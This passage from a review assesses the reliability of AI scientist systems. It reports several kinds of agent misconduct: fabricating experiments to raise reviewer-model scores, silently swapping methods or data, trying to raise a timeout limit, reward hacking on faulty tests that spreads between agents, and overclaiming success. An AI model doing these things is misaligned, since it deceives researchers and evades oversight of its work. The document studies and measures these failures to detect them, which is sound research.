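Neither paper shows that the model intended to leak tokens. A leak can begin as an ordinary mistake and survive because it improves the score. A search that keeps the best-performing version of an experiment discards only the mistakes that hurt performance.

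Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for leakage directly. They gave AI scientist systems data with a known amount of noise and a reference accuracy of one minus the noise level. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, a method that doesn't use those labels should score no more than about 80 per cent, so a much higher score would suggest that the method had used them.

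Luo and colleagues found none of the kinds of leakage they had defined in advance in the template-free version of The AI Scientist. But in at least five runs, the system used only part of the data or generated new data, although its prompt included code for loading the full datasets. The finished papers they describe didn't disclose these substitutions. Luo and colleagues blame internal feedback that seems to favour convenient solutions with high scores. That is plausible, but the system might instead have had trouble handling the full data. Changing only the feedback would help to test their explanation.

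Program-search systems have also satisfied their automatic evaluators without solving the problem, as Dharna and colleagues recount of FunSearch.

### Work that doesn't match its description

The most detailed evidence of incompetence comes from developers who checked their own system's papers against its code. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave their system a narrower objective than most, which was to improve on the method in one published paper. The system is given the paper and its code, proposes a change, edits the code until it beats the original, and writes up the result. It produced 18 papers from three original papers. Some of the team had written two of those three, so they were well placed to spot mistakes.

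One starting point was a method for recognising images that belong to none of the categories a program knows. The standard test code processes familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The coding agent often added a step that adjusted the results using statistics from the whole batch. Because each batch contained only one kind of image, those statistics carried information about whether the images were familiar. Measured performance improved, but the gain depended on the images being sorted beforehand.

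Miyai and colleagues attribute this mistake to a lack of specialist knowledge, and they expect the problem to persist as coding agents improve. But the mistake resembles token leakage, because the agent made it while repeatedly trying to raise the score and had no reason, based on the score, to undo the change.

When a reviewer model criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies (tests with parts of the method removed), the writing agent often made up entire studies. This raised the review score because the reviewer model had only the paper and couldn't check whether the experiments had taken place. The agent may simply have treated the criticism as an instruction to add text, but the effect was to game the reviewer.

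Scores were also a poor guide to honesty in the finished papers. For one of the three starting points, the team chose a paper that a separate reviewer model had rated 6 out of 10 over papers rated 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-rated papers contained more invented numbers and claims. These are only a handful of papers, but they show how choosing by score can favour fabrication.

The agent also cited papers that don't exist, gave real ones the wrong authors, and described trends that its figures didn't show. When a method did well, the agent wrote plausible explanations that the experiments didn't support.

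*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes similar faults in four attempts to turn a machine learning idea into a paper. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at a conference for AI-written research, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

One failed attempt was meant to combine a model of an unpredictable environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training program supplied them in batches. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1 per cent of the required steps. Claude Code, which was writing the experiment, then replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method and kept the original name.

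The AI Scientist responded to a timeout by trying to raise the limit. Claude Code stayed within the limit but changed the experiment. This can do more damage to the science, even though it sounds more obedient, because the result no longer tests the hypothesis. In this case, an agent that evaluated the results noticed the change.

The experiment would have shown little even with the right method. The game chosen for the test was so easy that the new method and the baseline both avoided almost every failure, so neither could do noticeably better than the other. The system also ran the test with only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Trehan and Chopra report another comparison that went ahead although the baseline was performing 95 per cent below its established level.

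The models in Trehan and Chopra's study reported success even after clear failures, and described modest work as "the first ever paper" in a field. Trehan and Chopra trace part of this to evaluators that relied on the experimenting agent's summaries instead of the raw output. They also suspect that training rewards models for being agreeable, but they didn't test this. The study covered only four ideas and used models from 2025, so its failure rate is weak evidence about systems at the end of 2026. The case histories are more useful because they show how a technical obstacle can lead to a false description of the research.

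### Chance findings from many tests

A system can also use the right code, describe it accurately and still report something false. If it runs k independent tests of effects that don't exist, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. For 20 tests this is about 64 per cent.

If each of the 166 data analyses in an average Kosmos run were one such test, the run would produce about eight false positives:

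| Tests of nonexistent effects | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 166 (one Kosmos run) | 8.3 | 99.98% |
| 830 (five Kosmos runs) | 41.5 | Almost 100% |

This calculation isn't an estimate of the errors in a Kosmos report, because some analyses contain no significance test, others compare thousands of genes, and some of the effects are real. If one in ten of the 166 effects were real and the tests detected 80 per cent of those, the run would produce about 13 true positives and seven false ones, so more than a third of its significant results would be wrong.

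Researchers can compensate for running many tests by using a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5 per cent by the number of tests, which for 166 tests gives a threshold of about 0.0003. Mitchener and colleagues applied it when they checked Kosmos's finding about heart scarring. But the correction makes real effects harder to detect, and it covers only the tests that someone counts, so an agent that corrects for the tests in its own analysis may overlook the other 165.

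Rodriques and Hinks admit that Kosmos often "chases statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings", and they think this risk grows with the length of a run. Part of the reason is that longer runs include more tests, and twice as many tests should produce about twice as many false positives. For a larger share of the findings to be false, the later analyses would have to test hypotheses that were less likely to be true than the early ones, perhaps because Kosmos had already found the obvious effects or was building on an earlier mistake.

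In a large dataset, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so a finding may be real but of no scientific interest. A stricter significance threshold would remove many of the chance findings but leave some of the irrelevant ones.

The developers repeat runs on one objective, which widens the search but also creates more opportunities for false positives, especially if someone keeps only the most striking result. A finding that appears in several runs is less likely to come from a coding error in one of them. But if every run uses the same dataset, a chance pattern in the data will be there every time.

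In Mitchener and colleagues' study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos combined ten proteins from the material surrounding cells into one score, and reported that the score began to fall 3.47 times faster at a particular point in the disease. The team had a data-analysis agent test this claim five times on the same data. It found support each time, which is good evidence that the calculation is repeatable. They then had the agent compare the score in a separate public dataset, where it was lower in diseased cells in all five attempts. This is better evidence that the decline is real, though the comparison didn't test the sudden acceleration.

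Jr. AI Scientist has the same problem. To improve a method, it makes up to 50 attempts to beat the baseline and stops when one succeeds. If every change were useless but had a 5 per cent chance of looking better, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one apparent success 92 per cent of the time. Miyai and colleagues accept that some of their successes may be due to chance and may not carry over to other datasets.

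### Evidence that separates the causes

Repeating an experiment helps to distinguish these causes, but only if the person repeating it changes the right thing:

| Cause | Same code, new random seeds | New data or a repaired measurement | Comparison of the paper with the code and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | The gain usually returns | The gain disappears once the measurement blocks the shortcut | The paper may describe the code accurately |
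| Incompetence | The result may return | The outcome depends on the mistake | The method differs, or reported experiments are missing |
| Chance | The gain tends to shrink or vanish | The gain tends to shrink or vanish | They match, but the records may show many other attempts |

The decisive test for the leaking language model is to hide the later tokens properly and measure perplexity again. For the image detector, it is to mix the two kinds of image in each batch. New data would not expose either fault if the researchers kept their original flawed tests.

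Gaming is harder to distinguish from incompetence when a mistake raises the score. One approach is to check whether mistakes raise the score more often than they lower it. This can show that mistakes were selected for raising the score, but not whether the model understood what it was doing. Explicitly forbidding the shortcut provides better evidence, because if the system still takes it, confusion about what people want is a less plausible explanation.

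Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming agents problems that each had one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. Even so, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

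The wording of the instructions affected how often agents cheated before any agent had an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record, where agents were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. People who write research objectives may also encourage cheating when they explain how the system will score the output.

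These results don't transfer directly to AI scientist systems. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Written notes also spread little of the cheating. Among new agents that took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39 per cent cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent when the first agent had seen none. Kosmos's agents share summaries, so they might pass on less cheating than agents that read one another's code.

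### Remedies and their measured effects

Developers have tried several ways to prevent false results, and Vaid measured some ways to stop cheating from spreading:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell the writing agent not to invent results, and give it organised records of the real ones (Miyai and colleagues) | Less fabrication, but papers still described minor experiments that never took place |
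| Limit citations to a checked list (Miyai and colleagues) | No nonexistent sources in the three released papers, but some irrelevant ones |
| Have an AI reviewer reject cheats (Vaid) | It approved only 1 of 172, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated |
| State that an audit has reversed a cheat's acceptance (Vaid) | Cheating fell from 96% to 68% |
| Have an honest teammate post a warning when the record has no acceptance labels (Vaid) | Cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 |

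Miyai and colleagues found the organised records especially important. Their writing agent tended to keep inventing results, even after they told it not to, unless it had enough real ones to report. Vaid's figures suggest that a system should also keep rejected work away from other agents, though Vaid leaves that remedy for future research.

*AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes a stricter rule. The system accepts a claim only if a recorded result, such as a log or an evaluation file, supports it and a separate reviewing agent agrees. The reviewer receives the hypothesis, the plan and the results, but not the reasoning of the agent that produced them, so it is less likely to repeat that agent's assumptions.

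In one test, the system had to multiply two large matrices (grids of numbers) in under 200 milliseconds, with accurate answers and consistent timings over ten trials. The first attempt was fast and accurate enough, but its timings varied too much. The system rejected the result and found that it had confused the processor's total working time with elapsed time. After the correction, the multiplication took a steady 3.4 milliseconds. The system investigated because the first attempt had failed the consistency requirement, and open research objectives often lack such a clear requirement.

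The developers also counted confirmed problems in the work of five systems:

| System | Matching images with text | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearch | 5 | 4 |
| R&D-Agent | 11 | 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 15 | 7 |
| Agent Laboratory | 18 | 5 |
| The AI Scientist | 27 | 8 |

The difference is substantial on the first task and small on the second. The developers audited their own system as well as its rivals. They also compared whole systems rather than testing AutoResearch with and without the evidence rule, so the difference may be due to the rule, to AutoResearch's other features, or to both.

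The system can also produce ideas much faster than it can test them. *AutoResearch* reports that in one week it generated about 2,584 ideas, queued 355 for experiments, ran about 22 experiments and validated about 14 ideas. Recorded evidence makes it harder to invent a result, but an accurately recorded result can still be due to luck. To check for this, someone still has to count the failed attempts or repeat the successful experiment on new data.

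## Checking the system's claims, code and papers

Reviewers can find only the faults that show up in the material they examine. A reader of a finished paper can judge whether its argument holds together but not whether the experiments took place. Rerunning the code exposes invented numbers but repeats any mistake in the code. Several groups have measured how well such checks work, including those done by other AI models.

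### Reviewer models

The Automated Reviewer of Yamada and colleagues uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five separate reviews of a paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A model then acts as area chair, weighing the reviews and accepting or rejecting the paper. The team compared these decisions with the real ones on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. Their human benchmark was a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees separately judged about a tenth of the submissions.

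| | Human committees | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would reject. o4-mini may have learned during training whether older papers were accepted, so the 2025 figures are more reliable.

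Balanced accuracy combines the two error rates:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2

The Automated Reviewer equals the human committees on this measure, and Yamada and colleagues call the two comparable. But the two make opposite errors. The human committees rejected about half of the good papers and accepted few bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer rejected few good papers and accepted about half of the bad ones.

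Suppose 44 of 100 papers merit acceptance, the share ICLR accepted in the 2025 sample. The Automated Reviewer would pass about 37 of those and 29 of the others, so only about 56 per cent of its passes would be right. A committee with the human error rates would pass about 21 good papers and 10 bad ones, so more than two-thirds of its passes would be right. This difference in accuracy matters more when good papers are rare. If only 10 of 100 machine-written papers merited acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would pass about 8 of them along with 47 others.

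These calculations assume the conference's decision is correct, although the NeurIPS experiment shows how often two committees disagree. The human and machine figures also come from different pools of papers, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge.

A lenient reviewer can still help compare versions of a system, because it scores them all by the same standard. Yamada and colleagues found that papers scored higher when The AI Scientist used newer models. Either better research or better writing could explain this trend.

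*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) relies on reviewer models even more. The system takes the problem and code of a published machine learning paper and tries to improve on the method. A reviewer model called ScholarPeer scores the draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, other agents run extra experiments to answer the criticism and revise the paper, repeating this until the score reaches 8 or the system runs out of rounds. ScientistTwo improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems, and ScholarPeer accepted 91.9 per cent of the resulting papers.

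The system had revised those papers to satisfy ScholarPeer, so the team also used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had played no part in development. It accepted 72.1 per cent. For 49 of the papers, the team reports how both acceptance rates changed with each round of revision:

| Rounds of review and revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 49.0% |
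| 1 | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round improved results with both reviewers, and because it added new experiments, it may well have made the papers better. In the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. That drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the second round improved anything except the score the system was trying to raise.

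The two reviewers also disagree about how the machine's papers compare with human ones. Many of the problems came from papers chosen as spotlights at another conference, ICML. ScholarPeer accepted 79.7 per cent of these human papers and 93.9 per cent of ScientistTwo's papers on the same set of problems. The Stanford reviewer accepted 96.9 per cent of the human papers and 69.4 per cent of ScientistTwo's. The comparison overstates ScientistTwo's performance because it leaves out the 15 spotlight problems on which the system failed.

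Fujimura had Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder review the same five papers, choosing them because neither was from the same family as the model that wrote the papers. Each reviewed every paper twice and could search the web, but had no access to the code or data. Gemini judged all five papers good enough for a workshop and gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1, and in only three of its ten reviews it was sure that the paper reached workshop level. On a study of temperature forecasts, Gemini asked for minor revisions both times, while Muse Wonder asked for major revisions once and rejected the paper once. A system's apparent quality can therefore depend a good deal on which model its makers choose to judge it.

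### The workshop test

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of their system's manuscripts to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". The reviewers, who handled 43 papers, knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones. They gave one manuscript scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45 per cent of submissions, while the other two fell short of the threshold. The organisers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring manuscript if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned.

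This is good evidence that an AI system can write a paper that experts who don't know its origin consider fit for a workshop. But the standard was fairly low, since the workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. At that rate, three typical submissions would get about two acceptances on average, and one or none about 22 per cent of the time. A group of average or somewhat weaker papers might therefore also have one success in three. The team's researchers concluded that one manuscript met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

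The people who filtered the system's output for the test checked, among other things, that the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. This was sensible, but it removed the papers that would have shown whether peer review catches faulty code.

### Checking one statement at a time

A reviewer's score covers a whole paper and doesn't show which claims are wrong. To evaluate Kosmos in more detail, Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them by origin. Some came from data analysis and some from the literature. The rest were synthesis statements, which combine the two to interpret a finding.

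Expert scientists then judged each statement without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it. They marked it "Supported" if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and "Refuted" if they got a different result. The team published only percentages for each type, but these match the following counts, which add up to the right total:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
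|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The interval for synthesis statements is wide, running from a little over one in three to three in four. The intervals are probably too narrow, because there were only three reports and statements from the same report can share a mistake.

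In the launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks wrote that 79.4 per cent of Kosmos's conclusions are accurate. That figure covers all the statements, many of which report a single calculation or a finding from a published paper. Most readers would take "conclusion" to mean something closer to a synthesis statement. A scientific argument may also need several statements to be true together. If an argument depended on one statement of each type and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 41 per cent of the time.

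Hiding Kosmos's code from the evaluators made the test more demanding, because they couldn't follow the same steps and repeat the same mistake. But some statements may have been marked "refuted" because the evaluator used a different but reasonable method. The test didn't cover what the reports left out or whether the statements were important. An expert who reanalyses the same data can also confirm a pattern that a laboratory experiment would later contradict.

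### How much work a run replaces

Kosmos's developers also estimated how long a person would need to do the work of one run. Their calculation allows 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis, in a working month of 174 hours:

- 1,500 papers × 0.25 hours = 375 hours
- 166 analyses × 2 hours = 332 hours
- 707 hours / 174 hours a month = about 4.1 months

This estimate counts all the work Kosmos did, including any that wasn't needed. A scientist who knows the field might need only 300 of the papers, which would lower the estimate to 2.3 months. Time Kosmos spends on a spurious correlation also counts as much as time it spends on a discovery.

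The team also asked seven scientists, who had supplied research objectives and received the results of a 20-cycle run, to estimate how long they would have taken to reach the same findings. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. Mitchener and colleagues call this average much higher than the calculated figure, but with only seven answers its 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.8 to 8.4 months, so the two estimates could agree.

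Rodriques and Hinks were sceptical of the six-month figure at first and describe such estimates as "intrinsically suspect". They defend it partly by pointing to the three Kosmos discoveries that people had already made, each of which had originally taken about four months. This comparison is more objective, but they admit that they don't know how much of that time the researchers spent on the discovery. Knowing that an answer exists also makes a problem seem quicker to solve, and the users made their estimates after reading Kosmos's results.

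Neither estimate subtracts the time people need to check the reports. If about one in five statements is wrong and the wrong ones aren't marked, a scientist has to check every statement that matters.

### Running the system and reading its logs

Outsiders learn more about a system when they run it themselves, because they also see the attempts that never become papers. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the template version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They had to write the template and supply two starting ideas.

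The system proposed ten more ideas. It classified several well-known techniques as novel, including micro-batching, in which a program learns from small groups of examples. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Another was supposed to save energy, but the system reported better accuracy while using more computing power.

Some faults were easy to see in the finished manuscripts. The median paper had only five references, and one passage consisted of the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Several manuscripts also contained invented results, which are much harder to spot without the experiment's output. Beel and colleagues compare the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate close to a deadline, but they were impressed that a paper cost only $6 to $15 and took only 3.5 hours of a person's time. They tested a model from May 2024 on one small problem, so the failure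 rate is weak evidence about systems at the end of 2026. The evaluation is still valuable because people with no stake in the system ran it and reported the failures.

The log of a run can reveal faults that aren't visible in the resulting paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo and colleagues also looked at how AI scientist systems choose which experiment to report. Machine learning researchers normally set aside a test set, data that they use only once, to measure the final method. If a system compares many methods on the test set and reports the best one, the reported result will tend to overstate how well that method works.

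To test whether this happens, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The template-free version of The AI Scientist picked the best candidate in 82 per cent of 200 trials and never picked the worst. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system picked that candidate 49 per cent of the time. A paper about the chosen experiment would look normal, because only the log would list the other four.

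Luo and colleagues also measured how much the records help an auditor. They asked a Gemini model to look for four faults: a poor choice of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of performance measures, and selection by test results. For each fault they assembled 200 examples, half of which contained it. They inserted some of the rarer faults by hand.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
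|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless for finding these faults, since guessing would be right half the time. The records helped a great deal, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require them for AI-generated papers. Even with the records, the auditor wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound examples. If 20 of 100 papers had a particular fault, the auditor would flag about 16 of them and 24 of the 80 sound papers. A person would then have to check which of those 40 warnings were real.

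More recent auditors with access to fuller records seem to do better. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into DiscoveryAgent's complete records and had its audit agent look for them. The agent scored 96.5 per cent on F1, a measure that falls when an auditor misses errors or raises false alarms. People who used the agent also found 14 times as many valid errors as people who reviewed the work by hand. The manual reviewers had only the paper and the code, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage came from the agent rather than the fuller records.

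The audit agents also caught an error that nobody had planted. During development of a predictive model, the research agents had gained access to the test set. Queen and colleagues traced the problem to a particular round, restored the state saved before that round, tightened the sandbox and reran the affected work. If they had only had the final paper, they might not have noticed the problem, and if they had, they would probably have had to discard the whole project.

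Fujimura built a review of this kind into every run. The research agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, had to save its plans before running the experiments that used them and provide a single command that regenerates all the reported numbers. A reviewer model from another company, Claude Opus 5.5, then worked on a copy of the draft and its records. It ran the command for all five first drafts and reproduced the results each time. One regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original.

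Claude nevertheless asked for major revisions to four of the five drafts. It made 40 criticisms in all, and the leading ones concerned what the results meant:

- In a study of tree cover, the correction under test had little to correct, so its failure to help was largely predictable.
- In a study of temperature forecasts, much of the main result followed from the mathematics of the forecast data.
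- In a study of crop diversity, the agent used the same database both as the truth and to audit the truth.
- In a study of small wetlands, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had gone differently.

The most serious problem was in another wetland study. The agent tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. As a control, it shuffled the summaries among locations, and the shuffled versions changed the results as much as the real ones. The agent's plan required a qualification in that case, but the abstract presented the improvement without it. Rerunning the code could not have exposed this, because every number was correct and the fault was a mismatch between the plan and the abstract.

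The research agent accepted 29 of the 40 criticisms in full and the other 11 in part. In the second wetland study, it rewrote the main result to state that it had not established any benefit from the summaries. The reviewer did not check the final versions against the records, so there is no measure of how many problems the revisions fixed or introduced.

An audit of ScientistTwo also found correct scores alongside inaccurate descriptions of methods. It reproduced the scores in all 50 papers it examined, but in 11 of them the described method did not match the code, and 19 of 1,840 references failed verification. After Nam and colleagues added agents to correct such faults, the audit found neither fault in 49 papers. This is a real improvement, but the agents looked for the same faults that the audit counted, and the result doesn't extend to other faults.

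### Correct answers to the wrong question

Mathematics ought to be easier to check, because a valid proof doesn't depend on data or luck. But a system can prove something true that nobody wanted to know. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left a large number of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists more than 1,100 of them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave the 700 that the site then marked as open to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. Aletheia writes a solution and checks it with its own verifier, which works in ordinary language. People examined the solutions that passed:

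| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Solutions that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 |

The verifier saved the mathematicians from reading hundreds of solutions, but more than two-thirds of the solutions that it passed and that people could grade were fundamentally flawed. These figures don't measure how many correct solutions it rejected, because people graded only those it passed.

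The 50 solutions that missed the intended problem were still correct, so a reviewer who checked only the proofs would have approved them all. Most of the misunderstandings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. Other problems were too easy because someone had left out a condition when copying them. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a fairly difficult problem exactly as Erdős had published it, and outside experts then realised that his own wording was flawed.

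The same problem affects any research objective. The system answers the objective as worded, and a person has to decide whether the answer serves the objective's purpose. The mathematicians could compare each solution with a long record of what Erdős cared about, but the person who wrote a new objective may be the only one who knows what it was meant to achieve.

The team found it harder to establish whether a solution was new than whether it was correct. They once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts searched the literature. One rediscovered solution answered a close variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese student competition. Another was already in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently hadn't noticed it solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had looked these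 solutions up. It could still have absorbed them during training and reproduced them without credit, which the team calls "subconscious plagiarism". They judge that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains why 13 divided by 700 is not a success rate. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature as well as ones it worked out, and the 700 include problems that mathematicians had already solved without anyone updating the website.

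### Proofs that a computer can check

Much of this human work becomes unnecessary when a system writes its proof in a language that a program such as Lean can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested models on 68 open Erdős problems, selected in advance for their interest and difficulty. It allowed $300 for each problem and formally verified every solution. Only the newest model tested solved any, and 63 of the 68 problems were still open at the time of writing. At a success rate of 3 per cent, the paper estimates that a solution costs about $10,000. That figure includes failed attempts, which no mathematician had to check for mistakes.

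Computer checking is also practical for very large proofs. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. A human referee could easily spend months on the 166-page written report.

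People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, because Lean can accept a faulty definition, as it did in an earlier swarm. Feng and colleagues add that Lean could not have helped with their greatest difficulties, which were misread problems and unnoticed earlier solutions. Selecting problems carefully beforehand, as in *FrontierMath Erdős*, moves some of that work to the start, so people do it once per problem instead of once per solution.

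Most research has no equivalent of Lean. A computer can confirm that a program produces a number from a dataset, but not that the number shows why neurons die. People have to check that themselves, so their time limits how much of a system's output anyone can safely use. Feng and colleagues point out that people who claim AI is accelerating science usually count the successes and leave out the hours spent finding errors and searching for earlier work. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who face more than seven months of reviewing their own agents' output, cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

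The shortage of checking also affects scientific publishing. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to a rapid rise in AI-assisted preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Journals and conferences assume that authors have checked their own work before reviewers check it again. When researchers can produce more than they can review themselves, that first check is missing, and Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that no amount of peer review can replace it.

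## Testing the findings in the laboratory

A hypothesis can fit the literature, satisfy every reviewer and still be wrong. For example, a drug may block the right protein but fail to kill a cancer cell that has another way to do the protein's job. Researchers can't learn this by reading if nobody has done the experiment. Gottweis and colleagues warn that even a drug that works on cells in a dish may fail in patients, whose bodies may absorb it poorly or react to its effects on other tissues.

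The tests of Co-Scientist's suggestions are the easiest to follow from objective to result, because the published papers include the candidates that failed:

| Objective | Who chose what to test | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia | Oncologists, from the 30 top-ranked drugs | 5 drugs | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia | Experts, from the top of the ranking | 3 drugs | 1 |
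| Targets for treating liver scarring | Experts, from the top-ranked hypotheses | 3 kinds of target | 2 |

Five of these 11 candidates failed, although both the software and the specialists had found them plausible. A caption in the *Nature* paper describes all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses as verified in laboratory experiments, which is true only if "verified" means "tested".

### Leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues tested the drugs on four leukaemia cell lines and a non-leukaemic control line, TK6. They exposed the cells to different concentrations of each drug and calculated the IC50, roughly the concentration that halves growth. A promising drug has a low IC50 in leukaemia cells and a much higher one in the control.

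Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Cerivastatin and pravastatin are both statins, which lower cholesterol, so the type of drug alone could not have predicted both results. Reusing cerivastatin would also be difficult, because its maker withdrew it in 2001 after it caused severe muscle damage.

Binimetinib gave the strongest result, with an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (a unit of concentration) in three of the four leukaemia lines. It was also the least surprising candidate, since doctors had already tested it in a trial with leukaemia patients. The trial found limited benefit in people who had already had many treatments and whose cancers had mutations in the RAS genes. Co-Scientist proposed giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead.

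Later, the team gave Co-Scientist clinical and safety data and asked it how doctors might use the drug. This time it chose frail patients who had already had many treatments. It reasoned, sensibly, that the body clears binimetinib by a route that common antifungal medicines don't disturb. But avoiding a drug interaction doesn't make a treatment effective, and these patients resemble the ones in the disappointing trial. Tests on cells can't show which group, if either, would benefit.

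Gottweis and colleagues describe the second round as a test of Co-Scientist without oversight, because the software received no feedback from experts while it worked. Experts still reviewed the output and picked the three drugs. Only KIRA6 worked, and its effect varied widely:

| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
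| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | The same |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | About a fifth |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | About a tenth |

In two of the four leukaemia lines, a dose of KIRA6 strong enough to halve the cancer's growth would have harmed the control cells more than the cancer cells. The team emphasises the 18-fold gap in KG-1a and suggests that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemias. This is reasonable, but the team proposed it after seeing the results, and it depends heavily on one cell line. The next step would be to test it on other primitive leukaemias. The paper reports that the two failed drugs had weak effects in MOLM-13 cells. KIRA6 also did badly in those cells, so the two failed drugs might have looked better in KG-1a.

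The team also tested seven combinations of drugs that Co-Scientist had proposed. Drugs are synergistic if they do more together than their separate effects would predict. For two drugs, a standard measure is the combination index:

combination index = d1/D1 + d2/D2

Here d1 and d2 are the doses that produce a given effect together, and D1 and D2 are the doses each drug would need to produce it alone. Suppose one drug halves growth at 100 nM and the other at 200 nM, but 30 nM of the first and 40 nM of the second halve it together. The index is then 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and any value below 1 counts as synergy. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells. In KG-1a cells the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other.

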